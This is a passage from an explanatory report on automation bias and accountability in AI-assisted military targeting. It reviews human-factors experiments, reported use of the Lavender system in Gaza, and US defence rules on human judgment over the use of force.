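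Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity should worry cockpit designers. That warning is fair for the events on which the aid failed, but across all 100 events the students with the aid made fewer errors, averaging 11.3 against 16.3 for those without it.

The formula for review shows where those 11.3 errors came from. The aid failed on 12 events, and the students did not correct about 6.4 of those failures. They made another five errors on the 88 events where the aid was right, perhaps because they were slow or pressed the wrong button. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have made 12 errors, so the students' supervision reduced the total by less than one error per 100 events.

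A military could therefore truthfully claim that a new system had reduced its total errors even if its staff caught few of the system's mistakes. Whether civilians were safer would depend on which errors had disappeared. If the software found more real depots but also produced more false labels, the army would get most of the benefit, while the people harmed would be those in the mislabelled buildings.

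The students followed the aid even though they believed, on average, that only about 82 per cent of its instructions were right. The true figure was 94 per cent. Those who said it had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it fits Cummings's concern in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that military decision aids may weaken their users' sense of moral responsibility. A screen that presents a recommendation as already settled could make a person feel less answerable, even if regulations name that person as the decision-maker.

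Better software may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, an update cuts a system's error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, but its reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60. Uncaught errors then fall from 4 to 1.6 per cent of the system's outputs, a drop of 60 per cent, although total errors fall by 80 per cent.

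### Does being answerable help?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the central claim about accountability in another experiment, published in 2000. Participants who were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than people who weren't answerable. Being answerable for how fast they responded didn't have the same benefit.

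Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found surprisingly little research on accountability among people who work with automation. One of the few other tests is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

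The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots.

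The researchers noticed the link with felt accountability only when they analysed the pilots' answers afterwards. They hadn't assigned anyone to feel accountable, so careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Imposed accountability showed no effect, perhaps because pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, and one more demand from an experimenter added little.

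Cleared analysts resemble the pilots more than the students in that they already have a supervisor, a clearance to lose and published standards to follow. If the pilots are a good guide, a new clause stating that analysts are accountable for AI-assisted work may not change how often they check it. The student experiments suggest that what people are accountable for matters more. An officer is in practice accountable for speed if orders require accuracy but superiors praise the number of targets processed in a day.

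Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Some of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that did not happen, which may be a similar case. Accountability depends partly on people explaining what they saw and why they acted. These explanations can be sincere but false, so an investigator needs a record of what was on the screen as well as the reviewer's account.

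A person may follow a wrong instruction without looking at the contrary evidence, look at the evidence but give it too little weight, or look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Even a good log of opened files would identify only the analyst who never looked.

### Orders, partners and training

Armed forces often try to make review safer by ordering people to check, adding a second reviewer or putting a reminder on the screen. Skitka's NASA report tested all three methods in the flight simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. None of the three had a measurable effect on either kind of error.

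Only training about automation bias itself helped. The experimenters told one group that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described errors of omission and commission, and explained how to avoid them. This is how the groups dealt with the six wrong instructions:

| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of six | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 | 36% |
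| They must check the aid | 3.31 | 45% |
| How people make errors with such aids, and that they must check | 2.59 | 57% |

The difference between "could" and "must" was too small to distinguish from chance, though a larger experiment might have confirmed it. The training had no effect on errors of omission, which is a serious gap for targeting, where a missed family or a missing hypothesis is an error of this kind.

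The second reviewer failed while watching the same display as the first and working on 75 multiplication problems the experimenters had assigned. A second analyst with other sources and no other work might catch far more, so the result doesn't show that two people are never better than one. But the test is uncomfortably close to conditions in a busy headquarters, where the next person to sign has the same file and a queue of others.

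Access to independent evidence wasn't enough either. The gauges and map were accurate, visible and quick to read, yet most students followed most of the wrong instructions. An analyst who doubts a depot label may have to request a new image or search another database. Since students caught only a third of the wrong instructions when checking took one glance, analysts whose checks take an hour need protected time and a supervisor who won't treat checking as a delay.

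The experiments provide less evidence about the effect of haste. In the aircraft survey, people relied on advice about three percentage points more in the harder rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the results don't isolate the effect of haste, and relying on advice was more reasonable when people could see less. It still seems safe to assume that very short reviews, such as those of about 20 seconds reported from Gaza, leave little time to consult another source.

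CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines how the user, the technical design and the organisation contribute to automation bias. Training can help the user, but it doesn't correct a misleading screen or give anyone more time. Those changes are mostly up to suppliers and senior officers.

### Measuring it on the job

Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Real stakes might make an analyst more careful, but fatigue, a long series of correct outputs and pressure from a commander might have the opposite effect. The catch rate of 35 per cent is therefore a reason for concern, but it does not reliably estimate the rate at any intelligence agency. The tasks were also simple. A pilot can check an instruction against a gauge, but an analyst may have to read dozens of messages to find a wrong sentence in an AI-written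 summary.

The British defence laboratory Dstl has found it difficult to measure how AI affects intelligence analysts. According to its *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), few military staff are free to take part in controlled tests, and the resulting data may be too thin for statistical significance. Analysts also rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. Some told Dstl that working with certain AI systems felt like babysitting a narrow-minded genius.

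An agency could partly avoid this problem by planting known errors in its analysts' ordinary work and removing them before anyone acted on them. If the analysts caught 60 of 200 planted errors, c would be about 30 per cent, plus or minus roughly six percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 20 points. Planting correct outputs that looked doubtful would give a rough estimate of f. Analysts who knew about the programme might check more carefully than usual, which most commanders would accept.

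## Lavender in Gaza: approval in seconds and an accepted error rate

According to unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, intelligence staff found during the war in Gaza that about one in ten of the Lavender targeting system's identifications was wrong. The army then reportedly let officers rely on it with very little checking. The Israeli military disputes this account.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas and other armed groups attacked southern Israel. Six months later, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which described the Lavender system based on the accounts of six officers. The officers said that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

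### What the officers described

Lavender reportedly gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain the method in an interview, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026). The army could choose the score above which a person became a potential target. Lowering that score would flag more people, and usually a larger share of them wrongly.

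Rehak says the software used positive-unlabelled learning. Developers give such a program data on known militants and on many people whose status is unknown, and it looks for people who resemble the known militants. The method doesn't need a list of confirmed civilians, but without one, developers can't directly count how many civilians the program wrongly marks as militants, so someone has to investigate a sample of the people it marked.

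Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch studied military publications on methods that could flag people as suspects because of whom they knew, which chat groups they had joined or how often they switched phones or homes. People under bombardment often move house and borrow phones. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it didn't have full access to Lavender's inputs.

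Abraham reports that in the first weeks of the war, officers had general permission to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to read the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. One officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was a man. The 20-second figure is one person's description of normal practice, although some later reports present it as an average for the whole army.

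The army often bombed suspects at home at night, with their families present, because intelligence staff found them easier to locate there. Another program, Where's Daddy?, helped track them. Even when the army had correctly identified a suspect, he might not be where his phone was. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, a soldier describes a strike on a flat whose owner had gone out and left his phone behind. The man's two young daughters died, according to the soldier's account in *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026).

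### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently.

In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says a listing in Lavender cannot be the only basis for an identification. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an unnamed military source adds that planners who took no part in the intelligence work prepare the strike, lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and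 the commander can reconsider if new information arrives. On this account, a 20-second check would be one early step among several.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF mainly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks. The IDF could have required an independent examination even if its officers spent 20 seconds on it.

The IDF's denials have also varied in scope. In October 2026, the IDF said that AI had "never independently selected targets to strike", according to Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. That would be true even if software scored people and an analyst approved the names. Its April 2024 denial was broader and harder to reconcile with the military publications that Human Rights Watch studied.

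RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders can't fully verify such reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. *NAZA* rests on interviews with 24 unnamed soldiers, but it isn't fully independent evidence. Abraham worked on both, and the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (2026). Investigations by other journalists at The New York Times and Haaretz support the claim that the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths, but offer less support for the reported error rate and the 20-second reviews.

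### 3,700 people and 206 hours

If 10 per cent of 37,000 labels were false, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. Being marked did not necessarily lead to an attack, so 3,700 is not the number of people killed by mistake. The reported figures don't show how many of the 3,700 the army attacked.

Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could get through the whole list in less than three eight-hour days. They would need about 46 weeks if they spent half an hour on each person. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described the problem in a 2021 book published under a pen name. According to Abraham, he complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

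Ynetnews reported that the IDF approved extensive use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90 per cent accurate. This apparently means that nine in ten marked people really belonged to an armed group. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. Lavender would sound much better if its errors were given as a share of Gaza's population of about 2.2 million. On that measure, 3,700 false labels would affect roughly 0.17 per cent of inhabitants, and the army could truthfully claim that Lavender left more than 99.8 per cent of civilians unmarked.

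No outside body has audited the 10 per cent figure, and it is less precise than it looks. With a hypothetical sample of 300 names, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, and the total number of false labels could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The result also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. A former intelligence soldier told Haaretz that reservists with no intelligence background had looked for minor targets and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. Checkers who used such a loose standard would have found too few errors.

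The IDF argues that its tools reduce the risk of mistakes. Analysts working without Lavender might have been wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, but none of the published accounts compares error rates with and without it. Even with a lower error rate per name, the army could make more mistakes if it attacked many more people.

The reported check would have done little to lower the error rate, because it could catch only women whom Lavender had marked by mistake. If women made up 5 per cent of the people falsely marked (another invented figure), the reviewers would have caught 185 errors and approved the other 3,515. That 5 per cent is far below the share of wrong instructions that students caught in the flight simulations.

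Whoever approved wide use of Lavender after seeing the sample therefore accepted most of those errors in advance. Under the threshold rule for air defence, acting on a label that is 90 per cent likely to be right makes sense only if a wrongful attack does less than nine times as much harm as leaving a militant alone. Officers waiting for a man to come home also had time, unlike a missile crew, to look for more evidence about him.

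### Civilian deaths allowed in advance

The army also reportedly decided in advance how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that early in the war it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*. The New York Times found a similar figure in December 2024, after examining dozens of military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* recounts that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The IDF told the newspaper that its directives had always required commanders to obey the law of war. It also stressed the scale of the Hamas attack, but gave no figures for its limits on civilian deaths.

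The military acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior an officer had to be to approve a strike, and that this officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive. According to Fabian, the military also said that no directive gave "automatic authorization" to put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

A threshold works as a permission if officers routinely approve the proposals below it. Suppose an officer who may approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians receives 100 proposals within that limit. If he approves them all, the threshold is in practice an allowance of up to 20 civilian deaths for each target. If he rejects 40 as excessive, it mainly determines which officer reviews the proposals. The IDF could settle much of this dispute by publishing the share of proposals its officers rejected.

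The law of war requires an assessment of each attack because targets differ in military value. Killing a driver for Hamas may bring much less military advantage than killing a rocket engineer, so 15 civilian deaths could be excessive in the first case and arguably lawful in the second. A fixed allowance of civilian deaths for every junior member would ignore that difference.

Such an allowance could also lead to many more civilian deaths than false labels do. If ten strikes on junior suspects each killed the full 15 bystanders, and the error rate was 10 per cent, the army would kill nine militants, one wrongly identified man and 150 other civilians. Perfect software would spare that man, and the 15 people near him if the army then called off the strike. The other 135 bystanders would still die. This calculation assumes that every strike reached the reported limit, and many strikes killed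 fewer people.

Estimates of civilian deaths can be wrong too. On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed several occupied buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill a Hamas commander in a tunnel below. One veteran told Haaretz that the decision had gone to the chief of staff because of the expected casualties, which fits the IDF's account of how thresholds work. Common Dreams reports that the military had calculated that roughly 100 people would be killed or wounded, but the veteran said staff later put the death toll at around 250.

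A witness in *NAZA* gives a much higher figure, recalling "approval for 500" in a single strike. According to Ynetnews' *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, the IDF calls this completely false and says nobody can verify the man's service or role. The film doesn't establish that any strike killed that many people. The evidence for a limit of about 20 is much stronger because it comes from separate investigations and military records.

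### Whether the reviewer can be answerable

One of Abraham's sources said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. If that is accurate, he could probably explain little about a false label.

There is still a case for holding such an officer responsible. The gunship crew at Kunduz believed it had the right building, whereas Abraham's sources say it was known that about one Lavender label in ten was wrong. An officer who approved 100 names should have expected about ten to be wrong, even without knowing which. Carrying on despite a known risk may amount to recklessness, though courts disagree on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The reported permission removed the duty to examine the intelligence, but it didn't forbid anyone to open a file, reject a name or complain to a superior.

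The officer could reply that other people had chosen the system, accepted its error rate and approved the shortcut. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews recalled constant pressure from superiors to provide more targets. An officer who spent half an hour on each name would have fallen far behind, and a colleague might have approved the rest of the list anyway. The reviewing officer had to confirm that the person was a man and probably got that right in nearly every case, but twenty seconds was too short to find out whether the man shared a chat group with his cousins or with a Hamas unit.

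The second argument is stronger for any particular false label, because the officer's check could not have exposed it, while the first is stronger for the decision to keep approving names under those conditions. It is fair to ask an officer why he went along with it, but blaming him alone would make him a moral crumple zone. The people who read the sample results are better placed to answer for the 3,700, because they saw the error rate and had time to think and the power to require a second source.

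If the IDF's account is right, the reviewing officer is more blameworthy, because the IDF's directives required an independent examination and a 20-second check would have violated them. The military would then have reason to investigate both the officers who made such brief checks and the superiors who allowed them. If the six officers are right that they had permission, responsibility moves up to whoever gave it. Someone is responsible for the approvals under either account, but the public accounts don't name that person.

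The commander who ordered a strike would have had the final say. The IDF says commanders decide based on the information presented to them. If nobody after the first reviewer looked again at whether the man was a militant, the commander was relying on that reviewer's 20-second check.

### Who has faced consequences

The IDF said in October 2026 that its post-strike assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, and that suspected crimes or breaches of protocol can lead to disciplinary action or criminal investigation. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, which summarises a +972 investigation, puts the number of cases examined by August 2026 at about 150 and adds that no senior officer had stood trial. TRT, the Turkish state broadcaster, is openly hostile to Israel, and the two totals may count different things.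 Even so, 150 cases would equal 1 per cent of the 15,000 targets the military said it had struck in the first 35 days of the war.

None of these accounts names anyone the army punished for a wrong identification by Lavender, though it has punished officers for other mistaken identifications. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven employees of the charity World Central Kitchen after officers mistook them for Hamas gunmen. Within days the military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. The victims' employer and several governments had demanded an explanation, and the attack that killed them was publicly known.

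Families in Gaza usually can't find out whether software played a part in a strike. On 10 October 2023 a bomb killed 21 members of the al-Najjar family and three neighbours in Deir al-Balah. Amnesty International found fragments of an American guidance kit and no sign of a military target, but could not establish how Israel had selected the house. The army might not notice a false label either. According to TRT Haber, +972 found that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone who had been marked and killed, which would hide the system's mistakes.

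In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on charges that centred on depriving civilians in Gaza of food and other necessities. +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* notes that a UN commission has described Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide. Israel rejects the charges and the description. The warrants concern Israel's leaders and the commission's finding concerns the state, so neither identifies the officer who accepted a one-in-ten error rate.

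The soldiers who described the system may face prosecution. On 11 October 2026 Netanyahu urged Israel's attorney general and the heads of the army and the Shin Bet, its internal security service, to find out who had spoken in *NAZA* and put them on trial. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* reports that he cited possible security offences and criminal defamation. The veterans' organisation Breaking the Silence says that soldiers who approach it now want stronger assurances that nobody will learn their names.

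## How US rules assign the decision

If an American intelligence unit adopted a system like Lavender, the Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomy in war, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), would mostly not apply. It covers weapons, and software that gives an officer a list of names or buildings usually doesn't count as one. Other rules govern how staff check a target, and they make the commander responsible for the attack. In 2026 the Trump administration set out to change both kinds of rule.

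### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This requirement is weaker than a rule that a person must approve every attack. The weapon only has to allow for human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and destroy air-defence radars within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. Nobody picks the individual radar, but the commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the time. The Pentagon could reasonably call that an appropriate level of judgment in an empty desert, but the same order might fall short near a civilian airport with similar radars.

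The directive doesn't define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association noted when the new version came out. American officials had told a UN meeting in 2018 that the word was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation. That is sensible, since a gun that shoots down rockets has to fire too quickly for the approvals a bomber gets. But the flexibility also makes it hard for an investigator to show, after an error, that anyone fell below the required level of judgment.

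Other parts of the directive are more concrete. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch the system off. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the area and time the commander set, it must stop or request instructions. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that these requirements are met, but the directive, like the intelligence agencies' Directive 505, sets no maximum error rate. The people who run the tests and accept the results decide how much error is acceptable.

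According to a Department of Defense summary, those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive thus gives duties to people at every stage from development to use, but sets no penalty for neglecting them.

For some weapons, it also requires a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

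| System | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon | Required, with some exceptions |
| Supervised defence of a base or crewed ship against sudden attack | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Exempt |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | The operator | Exempt |
| Recommendation software that is not part of a weapon | The operator | Outside the directive |

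Patriot and Aegis would probably qualify for the exemption for supervised defence, so the review doesn't cover the type of system behind the 2003 shootdowns, though the testing rules still apply to it.

Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, headed the Pentagon office that oversaw the 2023 revision. He told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

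### Why recommendation software falls outside

The usual American definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, covers systems that "select and engage targets" by themselves. The depot software only labels a building, so it does neither. The directive also explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

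The boundary isn't perfectly clear. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets and show them to its operator, so targeting software built into a missile launcher is covered. The Pentagon's dictionary also counts related equipment as part of a weapon system, so a lawyer could argue that software that sends coordinates straight to a launcher is part of the weapon. That argument is much weaker if a person copies the coordinates from one system to another.

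As a result, a missile that chooses between two ships may need approval from three of the most senior people in the Pentagon, while software that puts 1,000 buildings on a target list may not need approval from any of them. The difference made sense when an officer could be expected to examine each recommendation. If the officer checks a recommendation in 20 seconds, the software largely determines who is attacked, although the directive still treats the officer as the one who selects the target.

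*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close most of the gap. It could also cover a lot of ordinary software, since maps and weather forecasts influence strikes too. A narrower rule might cover any program whose output names a person, place or object to attack.

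Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms. It highlights weapons that are semi-autonomous by policy alone, meaning the hardware could select targets itself but the rules require an operator to do it. A commander could remove that safeguard by order, without any change to the machine.

### Who vouches for a target

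Even when the directive doesn't apply, someone has to check the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), a manual the military has since replaced, divided this work into stages. Intelligence staff built a file on the target, and others then vetted the target by judging whether the intelligence behind it was accurate. Validation then tested whether the target served the commander's objectives and whether an attack would be lawful.

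In the depot case, vetting should catch the error, because the validators, like the lawyer in the first section, mostly rely on the file. An investigator would therefore want to start by questioning the people who built and vetted the file. The manual also set a timeframe for "expedited" vetting, so the military was already trying to shorten this check before it had modern AI.

Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes the manual's warning, printed in bold, that a failure of due diligence could have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies. The warning is about harm to a campaign and doesn't settle what should happen to the person who failed.

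### The January memorandum and the revision of the directive

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum introducing a strategy to speed up AI adoption across the Pentagon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He told the department to accept that moving too slowly carries greater risks than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't do quite what its users intend. In terms of the air defence threshold rule, Hegseth made a general judgment that M, the harm from failing to act, is the larger one. That may be right for a ship under attack but wrong for a planned strike on a building, and a single judgment for the whole department can't reflect that difference. He also ordered a contract policy that would require suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models.

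On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators.

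The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so parts of the 2023 directive may already be out of date. An annual review could help by forcing officials to compare the rules with recent errors. It could also make the rules too unstable to enforce, if the standard an officer had to meet in March no longer applies by the time an inquiry reports.

According to the summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 makes commanders at every level personally accountable for ensuring that AI doesn't censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. The summary covers reliability under a separate heading, where it doesn't repeat this requirement. On this reading, the memorandum would make a commander personally accountable for a biased chatbot but not clearly for a false target label, though the law of war and the commander's ordinary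 duties would still apply to the label.

Hegseth also wants a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. He proposed it on 2 October 2026, and an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the proposal (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Putting one general in charge of how the military tests and uses autonomous weapons would make it easier to know whom to question after an error. But if the command only prepared the weapons for others to use, it and the headquarters using them could blame each other.

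### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June in a report that other outlets also carried, including NDTV, which titled it *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new version is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders know its text only through the passages Bloomberg quoted. The only public edition dates from 2018.

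A new chapter on the future describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. How serious this change is depends on what the AI initiates. If it orders another satellite image of a building and nobody stops it, a mistake wastes a satellite pass. If it orders an attack on the building, the person monitoring it is the last protection for anyone inside. The quoted passages don't specify which steps of the targeting cycle AI would initiate, although one states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

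A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't strictly conflict with the doctrine, which describes a possible future, while the official was describing the present. The assurance also goes further than Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require anyone to be in the loop. It would be more useful if the Pentagon said which decisions it considers critical. Adding a building to a target list may not be one of them, even if the fatal mistake occurs at that step.

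The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. An appendix warns that automation can't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for following the law of war, whatever tool they use.

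This makes the commander the person most clearly accountable. After a strike on a wrongly labelled warehouse, he or she would have to explain why the attack went ahead. But being responsible for the effects doesn't mean the commander has the software's test results or the time to check its labels.

The paper predicts that AI will also improve checking by comparing data from several platforms. But agreement adds nothing if every platform's data link the building to the same outdated database entry, just as it adds nothing when the same interference fools two radars. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could also compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. That seems a better use of automation, because the map comes from outside the military's files and a discrepancy gives the officer a reason to stop.

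Bloomberg's report appeared a few months after a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. The new doctrine adds material on reducing civilian harm, but the Joint Staff says the revision took several years, and it isn't known whether any of it reflects the war with Iran.

### The argument from speed

Supporters of more autonomy argue that a person can't approve each shot against an enemy whose weapons act at machine speed. For example, if 40 drones reach a ship within two minutes, an operator who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve 12, and the other 28 get through unless something else stops them. If the system fires by itself while the operator watches, the ship has a much better chance, but the operator has an average of three seconds to notice and stop each mistake.

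In that situation, the operator could hardly answer for a single wrong shot. Most of the responsibility would fall on the captain who switched on the automatic mode and on the officials who approved it and chose its settings. The captain would have to say whether friendly aircraft were nearby and what he or she knew about the system's errors. Those are fair questions because the captain could have considered them before the attack began.

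This argument is strongest for close defence, which Directive 3000.09 already permits without senior review. It is harder to apply to a mobile missile launcher that leaves its hiding place for ten minutes. A slow approval might let it fire and escape, but ten minutes is long enough for a person to look at an image. The enemy imposes little or no deadline for attacking a building that has stood for years. If software proposes 500 such targets a day and the staff can properly check 50, the commander creates the time pressure by insisting on attacking all 500.

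Delaying some strikes can also lead to deaths, since an enemy headquarters left standing can direct more attacks. A commander could put those targets first, but their urgency doesn't justify checking the other 450 less thoroughly. In a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the present approach as a sprint and compared the choice of speed to running with scissors.

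### Answering for the design

Some people who accept the speed argument would assign accountability mainly to those who design, test and authorise a system. Those who do this work have the time and technical knowledge that a reviewer often lacks, and can stop a bad system before it is used.

Engineers can also prevent more errors than reviewing officers can. Suppose a system produces 10,000 target labels a year and 4 per cent are false. Engineers who halve that rate prevent 200 false labels. An officer who reviews 500 of the labels will see about 20 false ones. If better training raises the officer's detection rate from 30 to 50 per cent, the officer will catch only four more errors. The same improvement in 20 officers would catch 80 more.

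Under a Pentagon rule that took effect on 8 September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code they produce with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat the code as unverified, put it through reviews and security tests similar to those for human-written code, and record the models and important datasets they used. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security.

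A similar rule for targeting would treat each AI label as unverified until someone had checked it against other evidence. The comparison has limits, because nobody can test a strike by running it many times beforehand, as a programmer can with code. But the record of models and data would be just as useful, because after an error investigators could find out which version produced the label and who had accepted its test results.

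An official who approved a system could still object that a commander later used it somewhere nobody had tested it. The commander could reply that no one had disclosed the limits of the tests. Both may be telling the truth, so a design-stage rule needs a written statement of the conditions in which the system works and someone assigned to notice when an operation goes beyond them. The error may also happen years after approval, when the official may have retired or joined a supplier. The McCain collision gives another reason for doubt, since the Navy charged only people on the ship.

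The senior review in Directive 3000.09 avoids part of this problem because it ties each approval to identifiable officials. But the review doesn't cover the recommendation software that helped speed up the strikes on Iran, so the Pentagon's clearest form of design-stage accountability doesn't apply to one of its most consequential uses of AI.

### Human control and Congress

DiNapoli argues for a stronger standard, meaningful human control of the Defense Department's AI. He cites IBM's claim that keeping a human in the loop helps ensure that "an actual person is accountable", but his objection to describing control in terms of a loop suggests that a person's presence isn't enough. Meaningful control would also require that person to understand the system and influence the attack enough to fairly be held responsible for it.

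Such a standard belongs in a statute, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive or let a deputy waive parts of it, and a president can order a revision within three months, as NSPM-11 shows. A law would bind them both until Congress changed it. After an error, the officer who approved the attack would have to explain the decision, and the officials who fielded the system would have to show that they gave the officer the information and time to make it. If the law required only human approval, the military could comply with a 20-second check and leave the officer to take the blame.

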